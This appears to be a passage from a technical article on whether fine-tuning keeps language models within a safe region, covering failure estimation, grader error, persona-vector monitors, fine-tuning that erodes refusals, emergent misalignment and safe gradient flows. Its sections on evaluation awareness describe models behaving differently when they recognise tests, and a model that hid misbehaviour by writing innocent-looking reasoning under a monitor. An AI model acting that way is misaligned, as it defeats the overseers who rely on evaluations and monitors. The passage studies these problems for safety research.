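At 75%, the weights pass a test with reasoning on but do very badly with reasoning off. Just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. Since operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, a barrier function for this model would have to take the worst value of h over all the settings people might use.

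### Rare failures

OpenAI estimates that its replay method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Bad behaviour can be too rare for such a method to measure either because the model responds badly to an ordinary request only once in thousands of tries, or because it behaves badly only in situations that hardly ever arise.

Rare responses to a known request are the easier problem. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model gave its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Sampling that much takes a lot of compute, so they used importance sampling. They pushed the model's activations in an unsafe direction, sampled from this unsafe version,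 and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the original gives an answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in 10, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it can still miss kinds of failure that the unsafe version seldom produces.

Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability for another, and the rarity of the situation becomes the main difficulty.

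Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across requests. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce a bad behaviour, fit a curve to the ten riskiest, and extend it to larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a margin would have to be wide to allow for a tenfold error. The method also assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution. If a model misbehaves only after a particular trigger, and no test request resembles that trigger, the ten riskiest requests provide no evidence of the misbehaviour.

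### Graders that err

Nobody can read three million responses, so another language model usually grades them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out what this does to a failure limit. Let TPR be the share of real failures that the grader flags, and FPR the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. A model exactly at the limit δ will then show a measured failure rate of

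FPR + (TPR − FPR) · δ

Kaplan's grader labelled every correct medical answer safe, but it caught 77% of the answers known to be harmful. With that grader, a model at the 5% limit has a measured failure rate of 3.85%. After subtracting 1.5 points for sampling error, a model must measure 2.3% or lower to be certified, so the 3% model in the example no longer qualifies.

People have to label some responses by hand to estimate TPR and FPR, and these estimates are also uncertain. Suppose labelling 500 responses gives an estimate that a grader flags 2% of acceptable responses by mistake. At 99% confidence, the uncertainty in that estimate alone adds about 1.4 points to ε, nearly as much as the sampling error on 10,000 cases. Feng and colleagues include this uncertainty in their test and find a large gap in performance between practical methods and an ideal test that uses the grader's true error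 rates. The correction also can't compensate for a bad grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports a case in which diagnostics showed that a comparison was unreliable but could not fix it.

At very low limits, mistaken flags far outnumber real failures. If the limit is one in a million and the grader wrongly flags one acceptable response in a thousand, it raises about a thousand false alarms for each real failure by a model at the limit. People could check the roughly 3,000 flags from three million cases, but they would not find the failures that the grader missed.

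A grader's blind spots affect comparisons less. Kaplan argues that they cancel when the grader scores a model before and after a change, provided the blind spots stay the same and the change doesn't fall entirely within them. This helps measure how much an update changed h, but it doesn't help measure the level of h, which the distance to the boundary depends on.

### Models that recognise tests

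The measurement errors discussed so far are accidental. A model that can tell when someone is testing it introduces an error that depends on the test itself.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it labelled almost all traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real traffic.

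There is less evidence that models behave differently in tests than that they recognise them. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that six models refused 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often on prompts labelled as evaluations than on prompts labelled as deployment. Some of that gap may exist because the two sets of prompts contain different requests.

A larger test set would not help. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it believes it is in a test and 8% of the time otherwise, and it recognises 90% of tests. The measured failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in deployment is 8%. Millions more test cases would make the 1.7% estimate more precise but no closer to 8%. A training update that only improved the model's ability to spot tests would raise the measured h without changing the model's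 behaviour in deployment.

Developers sometimes search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found activations in six open models that distinguished test prompts from real ones, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. How strongly the activations marked a prompt as a test barely predicted whether the model mentioned one. The absence of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognized a test. Frequent remarks can also make the results unusable. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being evaluated so often.

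Replayed conversations avoid most of the cues that reveal a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of OpenAI's replayed traffic as tests, against 5.4% of real traffic. But developers can replay only situations that have already occurred, which excludes most of the gravest ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

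### Could trait directions serve as h?

A measure computed from activations can be used without a grader and without counting rare failures. The leading candidates are trait directions, also called persona vectors. These are directions in activation space that separate a model's activations when it shows some trait from its activations when it shows the opposite.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor from seven of them: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, paired each with 30 questions, and recorded the model's activations. The direction d is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one. During fine-tuning they ran 115 neutral prompts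 through the model at regular intervals, averaged the activations into a vector a(θ), and computed

s(θ) = a(θ) · d

Nghiem and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the shifts in these seven numbers since the start of training, with 6% as the danger threshold. They tested it on 468 snapshots of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, trained on datasets they had not used to fit the predictor. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous snapshots (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. With seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9% of the dangerous ones.

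The readings can also show changes that behavioural tests miss. When three quarters of the training data was harmful, the power-seeking reading in Kaplan's reasoning model had made 71% of its full shift, but the model's answers with reasoning on had hardly changed.

The monitor has practical problems as a barrier function, though. Each s(θ) is a smooth function of the weights, so its gradient is easy to compute. But the 1.8% figure comes from a random forest, whose output moves in steps and has no useful gradient. The smooth alternative, ridge regression, missed 16.6% of dangerous snapshots and wrongly flagged 21.1% of safe ones. A barrier function also has to fall before the model reaches the edge, and the monitor gave little warning. Across 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before behaviour crossed the line in four, at the same snapshot in 16, and afterwards in four.

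The readings also respond to harmless changes. Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then added, although the correct advice didn't make the model's behaviour less aligned. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on matched safe and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The safe advice also moved the readings a long way, but the combined pattern of all seven readings still separated the safe advice from the dangerous advice. A single trait reading is therefore a poor choice for h, and a combination might do better.

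Even the combination depends on the conditions under which it was calibrated. After calibration on a method that trains a small set of added weights, it missed about 22% of dangerous snapshots when all the weights were trained. It missed every dangerous snapshot when applied without adjustment to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and 16.4% after being refitted on that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and recalibration did not make it reliable.

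Trait readings could serve as h only if someone showed that a reading within the limits implies acceptable behaviour, with a known error to include in ε. A high detection rate on past training runs is a weaker result, because it doesn't cover weights unlike those in the runs. The implication would also have to hold when the readings are used to choose updates. Kaplan describes an experiment in which researchers penalized a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent. Training that rewards good trait readings could likewise change the readings without changing the disposition.

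## Does ordinary fine-tuning stay inside the region?

The simplest standard for acceptable values is refusing harmful requests. Researchers have produced many training runs in which a model starts inside the region defined by this standard and ends outside it, including some in which the training data contained nothing harmful. Each of these runs rules out forward invariance under that kind of training.

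### Harmless data

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They started from each model as released and from versions they had given extra refusal training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. "Full" means training changed all the weights. LoRA uses less compute because it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix.

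| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 refusals | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 refusals | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 refusals | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 refusals | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

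If the limit is 5%, the four models with extra refusal training all started inside the region. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples, which takes 25 updates with batches of 20 and five passes through the data, moved all four far outside it. With LoRA, two of the four were still inside after 100 examples, but none were after 5,000. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a second set of harmless instructions, did about as much damage as fine-tuning on Alpaca.

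Guo and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of general ability as mild, which is more accurate for Qwen than for Llama. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 100-example full runs lowered the Qwen models' scores by 3 to 5 points and the Llama models' by 14 to 16. The Llama training was harsh, and gentler training might have done less harm. But the Qwen models answered most harmful requests even though they kept nearly all their knowledge.

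The damage was also easy to undo. After a 100-example run, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. Making the model begin its answer with an apology cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. So these models had not forgotten how to refuse, and a developer who noticed the problem could fix it with little effort.

### Narrow harmful data

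In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer changes how it behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, with eight open models and 13 training sets. They measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out any test item from the same domain as the training data. If r is the rate of some misconduct before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, their score is

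(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so 0 means no change and 1 means misconduct every time. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, because its capability tests fell by almost seven points. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may not be a sign of robust values either. In 48 of its 64 layers, LoRA did not touch the component that passes information between tokens, so the training may not have had much grip on the model.

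An average can hide a serious change, which is another reason to use several specification scores. Gemma-4-31B had a low average but a deception score of 0.425. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the original study's eight questions, and found that 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models barely changed. Guo and colleagues saw a collapse after harmless training, but Domingues and colleagues made only a single pass over the data with LoRA, at a twentieth of the learning rate that Guo and colleagues used for LoRA. Whether harmless data push a model out of the region seems to depend heavily on how intensively it is trained.

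Other replications found different rates of emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of answers to out-of-domain prompts were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned on both random seeds they tried. Training data probably explains much of the difference, since Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used insecure code. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions.

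Superficial features of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models alternately on misaligned and aligned data. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but the apparently rapid return to good behaviour largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tracked when misalignment appears by comparing models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the alignment gap stayed near zero until step 8 of 40, by which point the model had learned 93% of the task, and then widened sharply. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they could stop before the gap became significant and keep at least 90% of the task performance, though a smaller gap may still have been present. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,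 tried different learning schedules and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Early stopping may therefore work by giving up the last part of the training, rather than by achieving better alignment at the same training loss.

### Why a random update should do no harm

A model with billions of weights can move in an enormous number of directions, and it is not obvious why training on maths or recipes should affect the few that matter for safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) begin *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* by calculating that such training should not affect them.

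They measure alignment loss as the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses, for example refusals of harmful requests. They assume that the starting model θ* is already optimal by this measure. The first-order effect of any small update u is then zero, and what remains is

alignment loss ≈ ½ uᵀFu

where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that says how strongly the model's output distribution changes for a small weight change in each direction. Each eigenvalue of F is the sensitivity along one direction. Suppose that only d of the n directions have a large eigenvalue. Together they span the sensitive subspace.

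Let u be a step of length η in a uniformly random direction. By symmetry, each of the n directions accounts for 1/n of the squared length on average, so the sensitive subspace accounts for d/n. The expected alignment loss is η² times the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by 2n.

In a model with 8 billion weights, 1,000 sensitive directions make up one part in 8 million of all directions. If each has sensitivity 100, a random step of length 1 causes an average degradation of about 0.000006, compared with 50 for a step of the same length entirely inside the sensitive subspace. This agrees with the safety basins that Peng and colleagues found, where random perturbations had no effect up to some distance. It does not match the effects of fine-tuning, probably because the calculation assumes that updates are random.

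### How training can bend into the sensitive directions

If the fine-tuning gradient points partly into the sensitive subspace from the start, the model moves into that subspace at a steady speed and the alignment loss grows as the square of the training time t. Springer and colleagues focus more on training where the gradient initially points outside the subspace.

Write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ*, and H for its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which says how the gradient changes as the weights move. Under gradient flow, the displacement after a short time t is

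θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) Hg + terms of order t³

The first term is the initial velocity and the second is the acceleration. Even if g has no component in the sensitive subspace, Hg may have one. Springer and colleagues call a model and a fine-tuning task unstable if they meet the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts:

1. Sensitivity is concentrated. The top d eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
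2. Training starts out almost orthogonal to the sensitive subspace. The part of g that lies in it has length at most ε.
3. Training accelerates into the sensitive subspace. The part of Hg that lies in it has length at least γ after weighting by the square root of F.

Under these conditions, the weighted displacement into the sensitive subspace is at least γt²/2, minus a term proportional to εt and terms of order t³. The alignment loss is half the square of the weighted displacement, so it should grow as γ²t⁴/8, which means that doubling the training time would multiply it by sixteen.

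### A two-weight case

Two weights are enough to see this happen. Let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −x + cxy

and let training start at the origin. The gradient there is (−1, 0), so the model sets off along the x axis and y does not change at first. But gradient flow gives dy/dt = −cx, so as soon as x grows, y begins to fall. Since x ≈ t early on,

y ≈ −ct²/2

Now suppose that y is the sensitive direction, with sensitivity 100, and that x has no effect on alignment. The alignment loss is 50y², which is about 12.5c²t⁴. With c = 0.5:

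| Time | y | Fine-tuning loss L | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0025 | −0.10 | 0.00031 |
| 1 | −0.255 | −1.18 | 3.26 |

Ten times as much training multiplies the alignment loss by roughly ten thousand, while L improves only about twelvefold and its curve would look normal. Springer and colleagues write that gradient flow would run straight if the parameter space were flat and F constant. Both conditions hold in this example, but the path still bends because the fine-tuning loss is curved.

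A barrier function can miss this too. Let h = 0.5 − 50y², so the region is the strip between y = −0.1 and y = 0.1. The model leaves it at about t = 0.63. On the lower edge, at the point (0, −0.1), dh/dt is zero, so a check of that point alone would find nothing wrong. The second derivative there is −5.25, and a model at that point leaves at once. In general, when the first derivative of h along training is zero, one has to look at the second, which under gradient flow is

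d²h/dt² = ∇h · Hg + gᵀ(∇²h)g

where g and H are now taken at the current weights and ∇²h is the Hessian of h.

Even the second derivative isn't always enough to show that training will leave the region. At the origin, where training starts, h is at its peak, its first three derivatives along the path are zero, and the fourth is −75. Nagumo's condition does detect the exit if someone checks the whole boundary, because dh/dt is negative everywhere on the lower edge to the right of x = 0. The update test from the previous section also prevents the exit, because it assumes the worst curvature in every direction. It would allow only the first 0.1 of displacement, which is safe but stops training about six times too early.

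### How much of this has been shown

Springer and colleagues prove that if the three conditions hold, the drift occurs for some short period of unknown length. This result is conditional and local, although they call the decline "structurally inevitable". Unless ε is exactly zero, the period does not begin at once, because the εt term is larger than the t² term at first and the bound does not establish any drift until the t² term overtakes it. In the two-weight case, an ε of 0.01 would delay the start to t = 0.04.

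The step from t² drift to t⁴ loss has a gap. The proof subtracts an error of order t³ from a gain of order t⁴, and for small t the error is larger. A more careful proof cannot close this gap, because all three conditions can hold while the t⁴ law fails. In the two-weight case, the weights with no alignment loss form a straight line, y = 0. Suppose they form a curve instead, so that the alignment loss is 50(y + x²/4)². F, g and γ are unchanged at the origin, but training now follows the curve almost exactly, and the alignment loss at t = 1 is 0.013 instead of 3.26.

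The alignment loss can also grow when γ is zero. If the curve stays the same but c = 0, training runs straight along the x axis and γ is zero, but the curve bends away from the axis and the loss still grows as 3.125t⁴. So the acceleration that Springer and colleagues single out is neither sufficient nor necessary for the loss to grow. The growth depends on how training bends relative to the set of good models. An appendix to their paper lets the sensitive subspace rotate during training, but it adds the condition that the acceleration outweighs the rotation, which fails when training follows the curve.

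Their experiments test other parts of the theory. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had a judge model score the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
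| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to do damage | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but their figures contain two exceptions. When Llama was fine-tuned with LoRA on summaries and on maths, its harmfulness score went from 1.11 to 1.10. The same 100 maths problems raised Qwen's score most of the way to the one it got from openly harmful data. Whether harmless data makes a model more harmful therefore depends on the model as much as on the data.

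To test the first condition, they used 100 safe responses to estimate F for separate blocks of weights and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. An estimate built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of this dominance was inevitable. The steep fall among those 100 eigenvalues is better evidence.

Springer and colleagues then computed an overlap score for each fine-tuned model, uᵀFu, where u is the total weight change, using a random projection to make the calculation manageable. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was generally higher for the datasets that did more harm, although it did not identify the Alpaca examples chosen to do damage. With LoRA, it did not clearly predict harm. They suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions that the original F does not describe. They present the overlap as a way to assess risk in advance, but u is known only after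 fine-tuning.

None of this tests the t⁴ law or the third condition. Testing the law would require measuring alignment loss at many points during a run to see whether it grows with the fourth power of time. Measuring γ would require Hg for a full-size model, which they say still takes too much computation. The late onset that Schreiber and Goldstein saw in DeepSeek-V3.1 fits a t⁴ law, but it could also fit a t² law. At step 8 of 40, the gap would be 0.16% of its final size under a t⁴ law and 4% (about 0.12 points on their ten-point scale) under a t² law, and either would be hard to detect.

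### Is conflicting data to blame?

A rival explanation of the damage is that a few examples in a harmless dataset have gradients that oppose safety, so removing them should solve the problem. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples with two published methods and training Llama on the 100 that conflicted least with safety. The table gives attack success rates after training.

| Model | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method | Random 100 |
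|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| 256 refusals | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 refusals | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The paper describes random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples as doing comparable damage, but gives no figures for the high-conflict ones. "Comparable" also overstates the similarity between the other two, since low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 29 percentage points. But every low-conflict run ended with attack success above 50%, so choosing low-conflict data would not have kept any of these models inside the region.

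That is roughly what we would expect if training starts out harmless and then turns toward sensitive directions. Guo and colleagues propose a different explanation, that safety depends on a narrow pathway in the last layers that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. They measured sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of an estimated F, in each layer. Refusal training had lowered it about a hundredfold across most of the network. Training on the 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one component of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for training on science questions.

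The sharpness could have risen because safety collapsed, rather than causing the collapse. They estimated F from the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which is small when the model is nearly certain to refuse and grows once it stops refusing. In another experiment, they copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one and recovered 96.9% of its preference for refusing. A figure near 100% was to be expected, because almost nothing happens between those activations and the choice of the next token. The quick recovery with ten examples is stronger evidence that the ability to refuse survives.

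### Expressed values

Refusal is a narrow disposition, but two groups have tracked models' expressed opinions throughout post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example responses and continues with preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to Llama and Qwen models at intervals during training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early and sharply. When a 3-billion-weight Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak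 after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca left the probability of a neutral answer almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15. Both results matched the leanings of the data, though neither dataset was designed to teach opinions. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

Preference training with popular datasets then changed little for some topics and methods, but on climate change the SimPO method raised supportive answers by 0.27 and PPO raised them by 0.20. Bhatia and colleagues report that the changes were generally small and attribute this to the data, in which the better and worse responses differ mostly in style. So they built 9,453 pairs of responses that took opposite sides of an issue. Training Llama to prefer the supportive side on immigration raised supportive answers by 0.53 with DPO, a method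 that learns directly from the pairs, by 0.15 with SimPO, and not at all with PPO. PPO penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and the drift grew when they weakened that penalty.

Some evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning is also the training stage that matters most in large commercial models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash models that received only supervised fine-tuning after pre-training. These models scored much like the finished products on tests of unsafe answers, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers caution that the finding may not apply to other model families or later versions of Gemini.

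Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on answers to survey questions where the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. On questions covered in training, the models ended up more one-sided than their data. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect.

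They then tried to remove a Llama model's acquired preference. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix removed it from every starting point, much as the weights in the disc example move towards the target c wherever they start. DPO on an even mix left the models close to where they had been. For some starting points, no mix restored balance if the training included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers. A method that preserves existing values helps an invariance proof when the model's values are already good, but it also makes bad values hard to correct.

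Two models with the same measured opinions can also differ in how easily fine-tuning changes them. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Democratic-leaning models on Republican answers. Among models with three stages of earlier training, 28% of the answers flipped if the model had leaned Democratic from the first stage, and 83% if it had started out Republican. In two-stage models, the figures were 26% and 37%. A specification score measured before this fine-tuning would not distinguish these models, although some are much closer to the edge of the region in the direction the training pushes.

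Checking that the training data are free of opinions is not enough either. Liu and colleagues had pairs of teacher models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, one of them school maths, and trained smaller student models on the answers. With each test set, the students of opposite teachers differed from each other in the same direction as their teachers did. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering out examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

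## Can each update be corrected so that training stays inside?

In the disc example, a supervisor kept the state inside the region by adding the smallest sufficient correction to its velocity. In *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, Allibhoy and Cortés (2022) applied this idea to any smooth loss and smooth constraints, and called the result the safe gradient flow.

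### The safe gradient flow

Let f be the training loss, and write the constraint as g ≤ 0, where g = −h. Ordinary gradient flow has velocity −∇f. The safe gradient flow uses the velocity v closest to −∇f that satisfies

∇g · v ≤ −αg

which is the barrier inequality dh/dt ≥ −αh written in terms of g. With a single constraint, the answer is a formula:

dθ/dt = −∇f − k∇g, where k = max(0, (αg − ∇g·∇f) / |∇g|²)

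If training does not raise g faster than the permitted rate, k is zero and the update is unchanged. Otherwise, the correction adds a term along −∇g just large enough to bring the rise in g down to that rate. With several constraints, each has its own k, and a small optimization problem called a quadratic program finds them all together.

Take one weight x, the loss f = (x − 2)²/2 and the constraint x ≤ 1. The data favour x = 2, which is outside the region. Here ∇f = x − 2 and ∇g = 1, so with α = 1 the formula gives k = (x − 1) − (x − 2) = 1, and

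dx/dt = (2 − x) − 1 = 1 − x

A model that starts at 0 is at 0.63 after time 1 and at 0.95 after time 3, approaching the boundary at 1 without crossing it. A model that starts outside, at 3, also moves to 1, whereas ordinary training would take it to 2.

With α = 1, the correction in this example is the same size everywhere. With α = 4, training is uncorrected until x = 2/3, after which the correction slows it. As α grows, the correction starts closer to the boundary. Allibhoy and Cortés prove that, as α tends to infinity, the velocity at every point of the region tends to that of the projected gradient flow, which ignores a constraint until the state reaches its boundary and then takes the closest velocity that does not point out of the region. The projected flow's velocity can jump at the boundary, and the flow is not defined outside the region. The safe gradient flow changes continuously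 and also works in a neighbourhood outside the region.

Allibhoy and Cortés prove that the region is forward invariant and asymptotically stable, so nearby states outside it converge to it. The proof requires that the gradients of f and g not change too abruptly and that the region satisfy the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification. For inequality constraints, this qualification means that wherever one or more constraints are exactly at their limits, some direction improves all of those constraints at once. With one constraint, it only requires ∇g to be nonzero on the boundary, but with several it can fail because the constraints conflict. For example, a model could be at its limit both for complying with harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones, with every change that helps one hurting the other. The theorem does not cover a region that contains such a point.

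The inequality applies to the corrected velocity, so it holds for any loss. If h and ∇h were known exactly and training were continuous, even openly harmful data could not push the model out of the acceptable set. Noise in the loss gradient would also matter little, because the correction applies to whatever update the optimizer produces.

### From a flow to training steps

Language-model training does not meet those conditions. Developers can only estimate h and ∇h, and if either estimate is wrong, the correction enforces the wrong inequality.

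Training also moves in steps. In the one-weight example, a step of size η in the braking zone multiplies the distance to the edge by 1 − ηα, so the model stays inside only if ηα is at most 1. A large α, which interferes least with training, therefore needs small steps. Allibhoy and Cortés saw the same pattern in preliminary numerical experiments and left the formal analysis of step sizes to future work.

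Even a tiny step can leave the set if the boundary is curved. For example, if the state is at (1, 0), on the edge of the unit disc, and the data push it straight up at speed 1, the velocity runs along the boundary, so k = 0. A step of 0.1 then lands at (1, 0.1), which is about 1.005 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with an extra term that grows with the length of the update u:

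αηg + ∇g·u + |u|²/(2η) ≤ 0

In the disc example with α = 1, the same step now bends inward and lands 0.98 from the centre. They prove that if the step size is small enough compared with 1/α and with the curvature of the loss and the constraint, an acceptable state always leads to another acceptable state. The method chooses updates using a slightly stricter version of the single-update test from Taylor's theorem. Among all the updates that pass, it takes the one nearest to the ordinary gradient step.

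They also replaced the exact values with estimates from simulated episodes. Two simulated agents had to reach a target without hitting any of five obstacles, using policies with 800 and 8,000 parameters. Over all of training, 99.96% of the first agent's policies and 99.83% of the second's were safe by those estimates. With a primal-dual method, which adjusts a penalty as violations occur, between 2% and 85% were safe. An older method, Constrained Policy Optimization, reached 99.88% and 99.72%, so the gain over the best alternative was small.

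The guarantee behind these runs holds with a chosen probability at each update, given enough episodes. The number of episodes required grows with the number of parameters d, roughly as d ln(d/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of error. At δ = 1%, going from 800 parameters to 8 billion multiplies the required episodes by about 24 million, other things being equal. In the experiments, ten episodes per update kept violations below 0.4%, so the bound may be very pessimistic.

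*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) reuses old episodes to save data, reweighting each one according to how likely the current policy is to produce it. One of its error bounds contains the factor 1/ν^(T+1), where ν is a minimum probability for every action and T + 1 is the number of actions in an episode. For a language model with 100,000 possible tokens, ν is below 1/100,000, so the factor exceeds 10⁵⁰⁰ for a 100-token response. A second bound depends on how far the policy has moved since the old episodes, so it is more promising for recent data.

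Computing the correction is less of a problem. For a language model with 14 specification scores, solving the quadratic program takes trivial computation compared with the 14 gradients it needs, each as large as the model. Parimi, Ramteke and colleagues (2026), in *Reciprocal-Manifold Annealed KKT Flows for Constrained Optimization*, object that the program must be solved at every step and that the computation grows with the cube of the number of constraints. They use a logarithmic barrier instead, which makes the growth linear, and test it on models of power grids. The difference matters for a grid with many line limits.

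### Gradient surgery

Some methods for language models make almost the same correction. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the gradient of the user's task with the gradient of an alignment loss (lower is safer). It removes any part of the task gradient that directly opposes the alignment gradient, then adds a multiple of the alignment gradient.

The removal step is the safe gradient flow with α = 0 and the alignment loss in place of g, so it blocks any first-order rise in that loss, however safe the model already is. In the one-weight example, this would stop a model at x = 0 from training at all. With billions of weights, it removes only one direction per step, so it restricts training much less. But the method sets no limit δ and doesn't account for curvature or measurement error, so it does not establish that any particular region is invariant.

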